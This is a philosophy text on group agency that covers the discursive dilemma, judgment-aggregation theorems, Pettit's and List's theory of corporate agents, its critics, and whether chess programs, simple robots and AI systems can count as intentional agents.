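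Giving one person the final say avoids the problem but violates anonymity. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly do something like this, because their directors have the authority to keep the body's views coherent, subject to appeals and shareholder revolts. However, List reports a proof by Pauly and van Hees that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other conditions, the only possible procedures are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's judgments.

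The members' views may also happen to line up, or discussion may bring them into line. Majority voting gives consistent judgments if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments are the same as that person's. The three judges cannot stand in such a row, because each is alone on one question, anyone alone on a question has to stand at an end, and a row has only two ends. Some groups do meet the condition, but a procedure that works only for them gives up universal domain.

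The group could also compromise by choosing the consistent set of judgments that differs from its members' sets on the fewest points in total. This gives up systematicity, and for the judgments in the court's table it produces a three-way tie, so the court would still need a way to choose between the judges' sets. Each judge's set differs from the other two judges' sets on four points in total, while ruling for the defendant on every question differs from the three judges' sets on five.

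### Does the court's view reduce to the judges' views?

Under the premise-based procedure, a court can find a defendant liable even when most of its judges do not consider him liable, and its verdict cannot be worked out from the judges' views on liability alone. Suppose that in another case judge 1 again accepts p, q and liability, but judges 2 and 3 both think that there was a contract and no breach. Each judge has the same view on liability as in the original case, but the court now finds the defendant not liable, because most judges reject q.

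Philosophers say that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes if the group's attitudes cannot differ unless the members' attitudes do. Propositionwise supervenience, on which the group's view of a question depends only on the members' views of that question, fails in these two cases. But the judges' views on the contract and the breach differ between the cases, so the verdict may still depend on all their views about the case. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition. They propose that it depends on the members' whole sets of judgments, which is called holistic or setwise supervenience.

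The word "generally" matters because the judges could keep the propositionwise link by requiring unanimity for every finding against the defendant and ruling in his favour otherwise. On the original table, the court would then find no contract, no breach and no liability. Its findings could never conflict, since all the judges accept both p and q exactly when all of them accept liability. However, a single vote for the defendant would outweigh two against him, so the court would not treat a proposition and its negation alike.

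This escape is not available for every set of questions. List describes cases in which a chain of inferences can lead from any proposition to any other, using further propositions under consideration as assumptions. In these cases, dictatorships are again the only procedures that give complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of members' views while basing each judgment only on the members' judgments on the same proposition. This result also assumes that the group adopts any set of judgments all its members share, and that extra support for a proposition never makes the group drop it.

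Holistic supervenience needs a qualification too. The judges in the original table hold the same views whether they vote on the premises or on liability, but the court's verdict changes. So their views about the case determine the court's view only together with its procedure. The court still depends on its members, because people choose and follow the procedure. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* agrees that setwise supervenience faces no impossibility theorem, but argues that there are empirical reasons to doubt it.

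The court example thus rules out the simplest kind of reduction but leaves open a more complicated one. "The court considers him liable" could be shorthand for a long description of what each judge thinks about every question, how each one votes and how the court combines the votes. Sometimes the long description also explains the ruling better. If judge 3 misreports a view to get a preferred verdict, the court's official findings are still logically coherent, but only someone who looks at the judges will understand why the court reached them.

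### Why the theorem does not prove that groups have minds

The theorem is about procedures that turn several lists of yes-or-no answers into one list, and it does not prove that groups have minds. If a researcher combined three strangers' questionnaires by the premise-based procedure, the combined answer to a question might well differ from the majority's answer, but nobody would conclude that the strangers had become a group with beliefs of its own. The proof does not depend on who gives the answers, so it also applies to AI models that vote on linked questions.

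List and Pettit later argued from the theorem to group agents, which requires further premises, such as that the group's list of judgments guides what it does. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) dispute this use of the theory and deny that its conditions can naturally be read as descriptive. Colleagues usually talk before they vote and may change their minds, whereas the theorem takes their final views as given. This would be a serious objection to using the theorem to predict how often groups contradict themselves. It is less serious for the point about reduction, which only requires that some groups reach their views by a procedure like the premise-based one.

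Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, agrees that the discursive dilemma "does not in itself shed light" on the nature of group agency. He thinks List and Pettit's argument for irreducible group agents needs an unstated premise. On his reconstruction, they begin from the claim that people often succeed in identifying what groups intend. The rules people actually use to work out a group's attitudes from its members' do not guarantee that the group's attitudes are rational. So not all the group intentions that people identify can be both rational and determined by a rule. List and Pettit maintain that the intentions are rational and conclude that some are not determined by a rule, whereas Flanagan argues that they must be determined by a rule and concludes that some are not rational.

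The unstated premise is that we can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it. Flanagan rejects this because a group, unlike a person, cannot tell us what it intends. When a person tells us her intention, we don't need to know anything about the neurons that produced it. A group's spokesperson is a separate person who also has to find out what the group has decided. According to Flanagan, the only way to find out is to look at the members' attitudes and apply the rule that connects them to the group's.

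The way people talk about courts gives him some support. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), a majority of the United States Supreme Court voted for the outcome, although the justices' published reasons, taken together, produced inconsistent majority views. Justice Felix Frankfurter remarked in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". People still attribute such decisions to the Court, based on the votes on the outcome.

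Flanagan's argument about testimony seems too strong, though. A dog's owner can tell that it wants a walk when it fetches its lead, even though it cannot say so and she knows nothing about its neurons. Observers might similarly work out that Gulf intends to join the cartel from what its lawyers and sales managers do, without knowing how anyone voted. Flanagan thinks that behaviour other than testimony can reveal an attitude such as anger but not a decision to offer a particular contract. But drafting a contract and sending it to the other side is good evidence of a decision to offer it. He also thinks that groups have no behaviour of their own, but French and his critics disagree about whether what the staff do counts as the company's own behaviour, so Flanagan cannot simply assume that it does not.

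Flanagan also relies on a demanding idea of rationality. He considers the results of the premise-based procedure merely consistent, because its rule removes any conflict in advance, without the group reflecting on it. He allows that a group could reflect if its members took a further vote on which of the conflicting judgments to revise. That procedure would also be a rule, although a vote among three possible revisions could produce a Condorcet cycle. His point is that people do not generally have such votes in mind when they attribute intentions to groups. That does not rule out some groups having intentions that are both rational and determined by a rule.

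Flanagan suggests that group intentions need to meet only minimal standards, such as avoiding Condorcet cycles, and need not fit the group's beliefs. This would preserve much of what people ordinarily say about courts and companies, but it weakens the case for calling them intentional agents. List and Bratman both hold that an agent's actions and plans must fit its beliefs. A court that finds that a defendant had a contract and broke it, but does not hold him liable, acts against its own findings. A court that uses the premise-based procedure at least avoids that failure.

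## The workers' company and the theory of group agents

In the court case, one judge agreed with the ruling that the premise-based procedure produced. In an example from Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), nobody agrees with the result. The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. Their decision depends on whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would be effective and whether members could bear the loss of pay. Employees who answer yes to all three questions will favour the sacrifice, and the rest will oppose it.

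Suppose that there are three employees and they answer as follows:

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The employees all oppose the sacrifice, but each rejects a different premise, so every premise has a two-to-one majority. They unanimously reject the sacrifice if they vote on it directly, but the company accepts it if the chair takes a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results.

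This could not happen with only two premises. If fewer than half the members reject each premise, the two groups who reject them cannot include everyone, so at least one member accepts both premises and favours the conclusion. With three premises, every member can reject at least one.

### A plan that no member favoured

If the company uses the premise-based procedure, the chair can announce that the company intends to give up the rise. Pettit points out that at that moment no employee intends the company to do so, or intends to play a part in it. The employees form those intentions afterwards, because of what the company has decided. For example, A orders the equipment and B changes the payroll. The company's intention cannot consist of the employees' intentions, because it causes them.

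The employees did, however, intend to go along with whatever the procedure produced. Pettit can accept this, because he claims only that the company can intend something that none of its members intends. He holds that if we copied all the employees' judgments and their dispositions to accept the procedure, we would also copy the company's judgments and intentions.

That is enough to refute the simplest view of group attitudes, which the British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended in the 1970s. He held that "the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws" means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. If the workers' company has an intention at all, it is one that none of its members has. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, gives an example of the opposite failure. All the members of Cuba's governing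 party might intend to have coffee with breakfast tomorrow, but it would be odd to say that Cuba intends to.

It is less clear why three people who all oppose a plan would carry it out. After the chair announces the result, they could agree that it is absurd and cancel the order.

### Keeping faith with past decisions

Pettit answers that groups make decisions over time. A group with a purpose has to judge what opportunities it has and how best to use them, and these judgments accumulate. Sooner or later, its past judgments will imply an answer to a new question. If the group ignores that answer, its actions will not all serve the same purpose, and neither its members nor outsiders will be able to rely on the group. Pettit concludes that such groups are under great pressure to make their judgments consistent at the level of the group, which he calls "collectivizing reason".

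Suppose the company decides in March that the danger is serious, and tells its insurer so. In May it decides that the safety measure works, and in July that employees can afford to lose the pay rise. In September everyone votes against buying the measure. The insurer may well ask why the company has done nothing about a danger it considers serious when it believes it has an effective and affordable remedy. Each employee can answer that they rejected at least one of the three earlier judgments, but the company has no such answer because it accepted them all.

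But the company could also restore consistency by reversing an earlier decision, for example by now saying that the measure is ineffective. This would overrule two employees on one question, whereas buying the equipment would overrule all three on the sacrifice. The compromise procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own, would also reject the sacrifice. Answering yes to every question differs from the employees' answers on six points in total, while any one employee's answers differ from the others' on only four.

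Pettit allows a group to revise its past decisions occasionally, but argues that it cannot do so every time it dislikes what they imply, because nobody would then take its decisions seriously. This is plausible, but it does not show that the company should buy the equipment in September. Bratman holds that people tend not to reconsider their intentions without cause, and every member's opposition seems like a good cause. Pettit's argument does support the claim that a group needs some way of noticing when its decisions conflict and doing something about it.

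Pettit's slogan is that group agents are "made, not born". Animals are born with brains that keep their beliefs and goals roughly consistent, but a group has nothing that does this until people set it up.

On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how they could take that step together unless they were already an agent. One possible answer is that they take it by joint action. Three people can agree to keep minutes and abide by them without a fourth agent who also agrees, just as workers can agree to strike.

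O'Madagain raises a related regress. The result of a sequence of votes can depend on the order of the questions, so a group needs a principle for choosing the order. To choose the principle rationally, its members would have to settle further connected questions, which would need an order too. They can stop the regress by following tradition or picking an order at random, but then the group's rationality seems to rest on something nobody reasoned about. O'Madagain concedes that individuals are in much the same position, since a person's reasons also run out at some point. Pettit likewise accepts that members must follow some procedures they have never voted on.

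### From a set of decisions to an agent

Christian List and Pettit developed these ideas into a full theory in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They argue that a properly organised group can be rational and have beliefs and desires that are not just those of its members, so it can be an agent in its own right.

The standard of rationality they need is fairly modest. Pettit calls it "rational unity" and expects it only within feasible limits and in favourable conditions. If an agent meets evidence against one of its beliefs, it should tend to drop that belief. If it believes p and learns that q is true whenever p is, it should come to believe q or give up one of the other two beliefs. If it wants something and believes an action will bring it about, it should, other things being equal, tend to take that action.

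Joint action does not guarantee any of this. Pettit objects that people whose intentions interlock openly, as in Bratman's account of shared activity, could still adopt the rule that their group believes whatever most of them currently believe. Their group might then contradict itself from one month to the next.

On Pettit's account, a group is therefore an intentional agent only if its members have conventions that determine the group's purposes and judgments, and keep those judgments consistent with one another. The employee-owned company meets both conditions if its members treat its recorded decisions as binding and resolve conflicts between them. A group that only took a fresh vote on each question would meet the first condition but not the second.

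Like the court's findings, the company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, given the procedure they accept. O'Madagain compares supervenience to the relation between dots on a page and the shape they form. The dots determine the shape, but completely different dots could have formed the same one. Similarly, a different workforce with a different pattern of views could have led the company to the same judgment about electrocution.

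This comparison shows why the company's judgment is not identical to any one pattern of votes, but it does not show that the company is an agent. The employees' average age also depends on facts about individuals, and a different workforce could have the same average, but an average age is not a belief. The case for agency has to rest on what the company's judgments cause it to do, such as buy equipment and revise other judgments.

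Pettit considers whether something could do all this and still only appear to be an agent. One worry is that an outsider might be controlling it. This seems true of a shell company whose directors sign whatever its owner sends them, since its decisions are the owner's. But the employee-owned company forms its judgments through its own procedures. Another worry is that beliefs get their content from evolution or learning, and a company has neither. Pettit replies that the company's judgments get their content from the words its members use to express them, so "the danger is serious" means the same in the company's minutes as in its members' everyday conversation.

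He also rejects the objection that counting the company as well as its three members is double counting. The company could not exist without members, but it can form attitudes that differ from theirs, and he thinks this is enough to make it a distinct agent.

The resulting agent has no perception or memory of its own and relies on what its members see and remember. It either accepts a claim or does not, whereas a person can be 70 percent sure of one. It has views only on matters related to its purposes. Pettit calls such agents "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

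### The argument from explanation

List offers a more general argument for believing in group agents, which does not depend on any voting procedure. It has two premises:

1. We cannot do without attributing intentional agency to certain organised groups if we want to explain their behaviour.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

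It follows that we have a provisional justification for believing that those groups really are intentional agents.

The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises. List (2019) supports the first premise in *Group Responsibility* by pointing to the theory of the firm in economics, which treats companies as maximising expected profits given their beliefs about the market. Models of the Cold War similarly treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players, each with its own objectives and beliefs about the other. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's idea of a purely self-interested agent better than any human does.

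These examples show that attributing agency to groups is useful, but not that it is indispensable. Some economists instead explain what a firm does by looking at the incentives of its managers, owners and creditors. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts between individuals, and warned against thinking of it as a person with motivations.

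If the company has three employees, we can also fully explain its decision by saying how each person voted and how the chair combined the votes. But suppose it has 300 employees who divide in the same proportions, so that each premise passes by 200 votes to 100. If 40 of those who considered the danger serious had thought otherwise, the company would still have bought the equipment. An explanation that includes every vote therefore contains many details that made no difference. List suggests that in such cases a group's intention can be the cause that makes the difference to what the group does.

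A critic could reply that the majorities explain the purchase without any mention of the company's beliefs. That explanation works well for the day of the vote, but less well a year later, when many employees have changed their minds or left and the company is still training people to use the equipment because nobody has reopened the question. By then, the recorded decision and its role in the company explain the training, and a decision with that role is close to what a functionalist means by a belief.

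These explanations are weaker when members misreport their views to get the result they want, as judge 3 could in the court case. Any of the three employees could block the sacrifice this way, and the company's records would then contain the wrong reason for its decision. The truth of the first premise therefore varies between groups and even between decisions, and it has the most support where people follow the group's procedures in good faith.

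The second premise relies on the idea that our best scientific theories are the best guide to what exists. List compares agency with gravity and electromagnetic fields, which we believe in because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional because we may find special reasons to doubt a theory, or scientists may replace it with a better one.

Defenders of as-if intentionality can accept that talk of group agents is useful and still resist this step. Scientists often rely on assumptions they know to be false, such as frictionless surfaces. The economist Milton Friedman defended the theory of the firm similarly in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their returns, partly because firms that do otherwise tend not to survive. If that is why the theory works, its success is not good evidence that firms have the beliefs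 and goals it attributes to them.

This seems to be a serious problem for List's example from economics, though not for every explanation of what a company does. Competition may explain why surviving firms set profitable prices, but it does not explain why the workers' company bought this equipment in September. We can explain the purchase by pointing to the company's written decisions from March, May and July, which employees consulted before they acted. The case for realism is stronger when we can find the states that an explanation refers to and see how they led to the action than when an economist only fits a model to a firm's behaviour.

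List's argument also applies to fewer things than his definition of an agent does. List grants that even a thermostat can be interpreted as having a representation of the temperature, a target and a way of acting on them. But we can explain a thermostat by describing its parts, so the argument gives no reason to believe that the thermostat has goals. The argument also gives no reason to attribute agency to a crowd of pedestrians, since doing so explains nothing about where the pedestrians go.

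### Dealing with a group as a person

In a 2014 essay, Pettit gives another way to tell whether a group is an agent. He argues that we find out by engaging with the group as we would with a person, asking it questions, making agreements with it and complaining when it breaks them.

The idea goes back to Pettit's distinction between agents that are rational and agents that others can hold to being rational. A dog may drop a belief when it meets contrary evidence, but nobody can point out an inconsistency to it and expect a reply. A person can state what they believe and intend, and when someone points out a conflict, they can correct it, say they have changed their mind or offer an excuse. Pettit calls this capacity to be challenged and to answer for what one does "conversability". He regards anything that has it as a person, in a sense separate from legal personhood.

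The workers' company can be conversable if it authorises somebody to speak for it and the others treat what that person says as binding. When the insurer asks why it has not dealt with the danger, the company can buy the equipment or announce that it no longer considers the danger serious. Pettit contrasts this with an opinion poll in which the public supports lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Each respondent may be consistent, and the public has no procedure for reconciling its views, so there is nobody to criticise for the inconsistency, whereas a political party with the same programme would have to explain it.

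Members of a conversable group also have to think of its decisions as their own. An employee might read in the minutes that a certain company considers the danger serious and that this commits it to buying the equipment. She will do nothing unless she also thinks "we are that company". Pettit compares her to a man who knows that a person with his name holds two beliefs with an obvious consequence, but does not realise that he is that person, so he has no reason to adjust his own beliefs.

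This view gives Pettit a reply to Flanagan, who argued that a group cannot tell us what it intends because its spokesperson is a separate person who has to find out. A spokesperson sometimes reports a decision others have already made, but one with the right authority can also commit the group by speaking, as a person commits herself by making a promise. If the chair tells the insurer that the company will install the equipment by June, the others may have to treat this as the company's intention even if they had not discussed the date. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: authorising a voice, constructing that voice, a capacity for commitment, flexibility in pursuing purposes, and the acquiescence of the individuals involved.

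What a group says is good evidence of its intentions only if its words guide its conduct. A company might publish a safety policy that its managers ignore, and employ a press officer who can answer any question about it. Insurers who relied on those answers would be wrong about what the company was going to do. Conversability also cannot be necessary for intentional agency, since Pettit himself thinks that non-human animals are intentional agents. A group that said nothing to anyone could still pursue goals.

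### Could roles do all the work?

The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks that individual people are the only agents in any of these cases. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), he explains talk about what companies do in terms of what individuals do in roles that they and others have accepted. An authorised person can act as a proxy for others. When the chair signs an order for safety equipment, the signature counts as the company's purchase because people have assigned the chair that role, just as they have assigned certain pieces of paper the role of money.

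Ludwig's view is harder to refute than Quinton's because it does not require any member to share the attitude attributed to the company. The employees have accepted a procedure, each plays a part in it, and its result counts as the company's decision. The result is unwelcome to all of them, but the same can happen when three friends agree to watch whichever film has the best average rating. They may end up with a film that none of them would have chosen, and nobody would conclude that a fourth agent wanted to see it.

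List and Pettit can reply that the friends' arrangement ends with the film, whereas a company's decisions constrain one another over years and its members correct conflicts between them. They already accept most of what Ludwig says, including that a company acts only through people and that facts about those people determine what the company thinks. They disagree with him about whether a system made up entirely of agents in roles can be an agent in its own right.

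List draws an analogy with the human body. A person's actions depend on her cerebellum, but they are hers, not the cerebellum's. List thinks they would still be hers if another agent took over the cerebellum's work. If so, a whole can be an agent even when one of its parts is also an agent. But everyone already regards the person in the analogy as an agent, so it shows that companies could be agents, but not whether they are.

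How to interpret Ludwig's account depends largely on whether one accepts functionalism. If a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, Ludwig has described the mechanism that plays it in a company, much as a neuroscientist might describe the mechanism in a brain. If having a belief takes more than that, his account explains why we talk as though companies had beliefs when they do not. His account also challenges the first premise of List's argument, because it lets us describe a company's behaviour in terms of individual agents alone. List then has to claim that describing the company as an agent explains something that the longer description of individuals leaves out, as it seemed to when the company went on training people after its workforce had changed.

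### Members' reasons and real organisations

O'Madagain worries instead about the quality of a group's beliefs. The procedures that List and Pettit discuss combine members' answers but do not require members to give their reasons. If one of us thinks a vaccine causes autism because today is Tuesday, the rest of us should disregard that opinion, but a vote would still count it. A and C might both consider the electrical danger serious, A because of a burnt cable and C because of a dream. The company would then hold a belief for which its members share no evidence.

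Separate reasons can also be an advantage. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If three employees each have a 60 percent chance of being right about the danger, their majority has a chance of about 65 percent, which approaches certainty as more such voters are added. C's dream is a problem because it makes C's vote no more reliable than a guess, whatever A's reason was. A company can reduce this risk by asking members to explain their votes, but it will not respond well to evidence if nobody ever asks.

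On technical questions, most members may be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. List and Pettit suggest giving each premise to a group of experts. An electrician in the company could judge the danger, an engineer the safety measure and an accountant the cost. This is closer to how large firms work, and it lets a company act on a combination of judgments that no one has considered as a whole. O'Madagain asks how the members would choose the experts, since people who lack expertise are bad at recognising it in others. That is a practical problem for many organisations, but it does not count against their being agents, because an agent can have poor judgment.

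Most people in a large firm do not vote on anything important. Pettit replies that members can endorse a decision without voting for it, if everyone knows they have the power to challenge it or leave and they do neither. The reply is more convincing for a partner in a small firm than for an employee who cannot afford to lose her job. However, an organisation might be an agent even if its members went along with its decisions reluctantly. Their reluctance would matter more to whether it treats them fairly than to whether it is an agent.

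Members still control whether they act for the group. If the company asks C to sign the order for the equipment, she has to decide whether to put the company's plan ahead of her own view that the loss of pay is unbearable. Pettit thinks C makes this decision as an individual, and he rejects the idea that she and the company are two persons competing inside one head. Group agents therefore have less secure control over their actions than people have over their limbs, and a company whose members regularly refused to carry out its decisions would stop being an agent.

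Several of these objections concern premise-based voting. List and Pettit replied to critics in a symposium on their book that they had meant this procedure only as an illustration. Their theory requires a group to be organised so that its attitudes stay coherent and guide its actions, which can be done in many ways. For example, the employees might vote provisionally on every question, notice that the answers conflict and talk until they agree on which one to change.

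If they do, they may well decide that the safety measure is not good enough and keep their pay rise. The company would then intend exactly what all its members wanted. It would still be as much an agent by List and Pettit's standard, because it would have noticed a conflict in its judgments and resolved it before acting.

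## The chess program and the robot put to the corporate tests

Neither French's test nor List and Pettit's standard depends on what an agent is made of, so both could apply to machines. John Danley saw this as a reason to reject French's test. In his 1980 reply, he argued that a company intends things in a very different sense from a biological person, and that French conflated the two senses. If we accept the company's sense, Danley thought, we may have to say that plants, animals and machines, such as a chess computer, have intentions too.

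On French's 1979 account, a chess computer seems to act intentionally. It examines many moves, and a rule determines which one counts as its move, much as Gulf's recognition rules determine which votes count as Gulf's decision. It has no organisation chart, but the part that searches for moves and the part that scores positions have something like roles. Its policy is to win, and its programmers have turned that policy into a way of scoring positions. In one respect it fits the account better than Gulf does, because its scores determine its move, whereas Gulf's profit policy might have had nothing to do with the executives' votes if they had all taken bribes.

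French's later account, which treats intentions as parts of plans, is harder for a chess program to satisfy. A simple program searches afresh every turn and drops its previous line of play as soon as another scores higher. It has nothing that resists reconsideration, as plans do in Bratman's theory. A program that stored a plan and dropped it only for a good reason would come closer to satisfying the later account, so that account excludes some machines but not others.

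Danley's unwelcome cases are also not equally strong, and his objection depends mainly on machines. Most people already think that a dog can mean to get at the food on the table, so a sense of "intend" that covers animals is not obviously wrong. Plants would be a bigger problem for French, but a plant has no procedure for making decisions and no policy for decisions to fit.

### Rejecting the test or accepting the machine

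Someone who agrees with Danley needs a test that the chess computer fails. Axeman offers one by requiring an agent to plan an act in its mind and carry it out with its body. She concludes that French's descriptions of a company's reasons are metaphorical, and she would presumably say the same of a program's reasons. But we would need an independent reason to think that only a human mind can intend. The chess computer does not provide one, because it is a counterexample to French only for people who already believe that machines do not intend anything.

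Danley thought a company is more like a machine than an organism. People design, modify and operate it, and a few of them control it for their own benefit, so he wanted moral concern to focus on the designers and operators. He also raised problems about how a company could feel remorse or undergo punishment. These are good questions about blame, but someone could share his worries and still think that the company, or the machine, intends something. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, but he thinks the system may still be an agent. The law does not settle the matter either. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) ask whether the grounds for holding companies morally responsible help with AI. They consider the legal question hardly worth investigating because courts already hold non-human agents legally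 responsible.

The other response to Danley is to accept that the chess computer has intentions, or something close to them. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses IBM's computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Afterwards, Kasparov and his team could clearly see the purposes of its winning attack. While Kasparov was attacking its king, the computer calculated that it had time to take a vulnerable pawn elsewhere on the board. Dennett insists that Deep Blue, not its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, found these moves.

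Dennett defines an intentional system as something whose behaviour we can explain and predict well enough by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He calls this taking the "intentional stance" towards it. The stance works well for Deep Blue, because an opponent who wants to predict the computer's next move has to ask what it is trying to achieve, but badly for a volcano, which we can explain better by physical laws.

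List treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency, but he denies that agency consists in it. On his realist view, an agent must actually meet his three conditions. His view and Dennett's can therefore give different results. When only a few pieces remain, some chess programs look up the position in a table that another program computed in advance. An opponent could explain the moves by saying that the program wants to give checkmate and sees how to do it, which would seem to satisfy Dennett. List would have to ask whether anything in the program plays the role of a goal, or whether the goal played a role only when programmers built the table.

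List also compares the intentional stance with Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a human's. He expects anything we can successfully interpret as an agent to do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa. The connection is looser for systems trained to imitate people, such as current language models, because they might reproduce the signs of a capacity without having it.

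### A robot that rights bottles

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit use a machine much simpler than Deep Blue to introduce the idea of an agent. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit describes it as a robot six inches high, with wheels, two small arms and bug-like eyes on stems. It stands on a table with half a dozen bottles. The robot goes over to any bottle lying on its side and sets it upright, and it leaves the bottles alone if they are all upright.

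Pettit thinks we naturally regard this robot as an agent. It reacts to fallen bottles across different sorts of stimuli, so we can reasonably say that it represents its surroundings. It acts when it represents a bottle as fallen and stops when it represents none as fallen, so we can take it to have the purpose of keeping the bottles upright. And it more or less reliably does what would achieve that purpose if its representations were correct.

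The robot sometimes fails. It does not right bottles in the dark, a photograph of a fallen bottle can mislead it, and it may knock bottles too near the edge off the table. Pettit therefore requires an agent to be reliable only in normal conditions, both in forming representations and in acting on them. The mistake with the photograph strengthens the case for agency. If the robot tries to lift the bottle in the photograph, we can explain this by saying that it represents a bottle where there is none. Without the idea of a false representation, it would be harder to say what had gone wrong.

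The robot is still a minimal agent. It has one purpose, whereas a cat has many and combines information from several senses. The robot responds immediately to whatever it detects, so it has no plans that settle what it will do later, and therefore no intentions in Bratman's sense. It is not a moral agent, because it cannot consider whether it ought to set bottles upright. It also has so few representations that it rarely has to reconcile them, whereas reconciling them was the main difficulty for the workers' company.

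List's argument from explanation gives little support for calling the robot an agent. The argument supports belief only in agents that we need in order to explain what happens, and an engineer could explain everything the robot does by describing its sensors and motors, just as she could with a thermostat. The case for the robot therefore rests on the definition alone. The case for Deep Blue is stronger. A complete record of its calculations would explain why it took the pawn, but most of the record would concern moves that made no difference to that choice. The explanation that "it saw that its king was safe for long enough" identifies what made the difference.

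### From groups to artificial agents

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, extends List and Pettit's conditions from groups to artificial agents generally, and argues that agents that meet them should have rights like those of companies. The agents would have to be rational, interact with other agents, be fit to be held responsible, and be able to take part in a system of mutual obligations, which is what List and Pettit mean by being a person. Of these conditions, only rationality bears directly on intention.

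She illustrates rationality with a thermostat. Suppose it registers 15°C and has a target of 25°C, but cools the room to 10°C even though it isn't broken. It has something like a representation and something like a goal, but it combines them in a way that makes no sense, so it is not a rational agent. An artificial agent passes the rationality test if what it does fits its goals and representations, whatever goes on inside it.

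Laukyte adds that even a properly working thermostat does not want or intend anything. Following Dennett, she says only that we can explain an artificial agent's behaviour as if the agent were rational and had intentions. This is weaker than List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real, but it may be enough for her purposes. If the law gives companies rights because people can deal with them as if they were agents, consistency is a reason to treat similar machines similarly. But the argument cannot show that a machine literally intends something, because it includes no claim that companies do.

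In a note, Laukyte writes that List and Pettit "seem to reject that parallel", because they contrast a "bare-bones" robot with the full agency of groups, while she has a much wider class of artificial agents in mind. List later cited the same robot as a sign that the parallel was already in the book. Both readings are possible, because a robot that sets bottles upright shows how little agency requires but can do much less than a company.

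Laukyte considers two differences that might undermine the parallel. The first is that groups have members and artificial agents generally do not. She replies that List and Pettit regard a group agent as a single entity, not as a collection of people. The second is that the two have different kinds of autonomy. A group acts only through its members, although its attitudes may differ from theirs. An artificial agent gets its autonomy from its designers, but can extend it by learning from experience and acting over long periods without direct human control. Laukyte considers the objection that this is too little autonomy for a responsible agent, and answers that the limit is set by present technology and that engineers may overcome it. Her answer is reasonable for agents that could be built in the future, but it does not answer the objection for existing ones.

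### One kind of agency, three kinds of hardware

List makes the stronger claim that some AI systems are intentional agents in the same sense as some companies. His argument in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* runs roughly as follows:

1. An intentional agent is anything that meets List's three conditions, which concern only what its states do.
2. Biological, electronic and social hardware could therefore all support an agent.
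3. People who study companies and AI systems routinely explain what they do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and these explanations work.
4. Their success is good evidence that suitably organised companies and sophisticated AI systems meet the conditions in the first step.

List goes further and describes group agents as a special case of AI. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, such as voting systems, that we can understand as computations carried out by people. A company's decision structure is software of this kind. Like a computer system, a company combines information from different sources, revises its view of the world and has to keep that view coherent. In the workers' company's premise-based procedure, for example, the employees provide the inputs and the chair applies a rule that a short program could apply instead.

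The comparison removes one objection to AI agency, that only living things can be agents, but it does not establish that any particular electronic system is an agent. If companies are AI systems that intend things, then some AI systems intend things, namely companies. Whether Deep Blue does too depends on the third and fourth steps, and on whether its states play the role of beliefs and goals.

List does not count every AI system as an autonomous agent. He gives robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots as examples of systems with limited capacities, and suggests we might do better to regard some such systems as advanced tools. Yet a floor cleaner that detects dirt and goes to remove it seems to do about as much as the robot that rights bottles. One way to reconcile the two judgments is to say that a thing can be an agent by the minimal definition and still be too simple for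 its agency to matter, in which case we learn little about a machine from the word "agent" alone.

The comparison may make a reader who is confident that companies have intentions more willing to attribute them to machines. It may also make a reader who is confident that machines have none less willing to attribute them to companies, which was Danley's reasoning. As List notes, Hakli and Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible.

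### Made of people or made by people

A referee for List's paper thought the case for AI agency might be weaker than the case for corporate agency because people are part of a company but only design, build and run an AI system. List and Pettit used their theorem on combining judgments to argue that a company's attitudes do not simply reduce to its members' attitudes, and there is no similar theorem about AI systems and the people who make them.

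List replies that none is necessary. A company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, given their procedure, so it is natural to suspect that the company has no attitudes over and above theirs. The theorem was a response to that suspicion. An AI system's attitudes do not supervene on its designers' attitudes, because the designers are only among the causes of what it does. List compares them to parents, who do much to shape a person but are not the agents of her actions as an adult. Some AI systems might even evolve in an artificial environment and have no human designer.

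He seems to be right that there is no supervenience here. Suppose a team trains two copies of a chess program in the same way, but random choices in the training turn out differently. One copy may come to prefer a different opening from the other, although the team's beliefs and wishes are the same. The workers' company could vary like this, with its members' attitudes unchanged, only if its procedure left something to chance.

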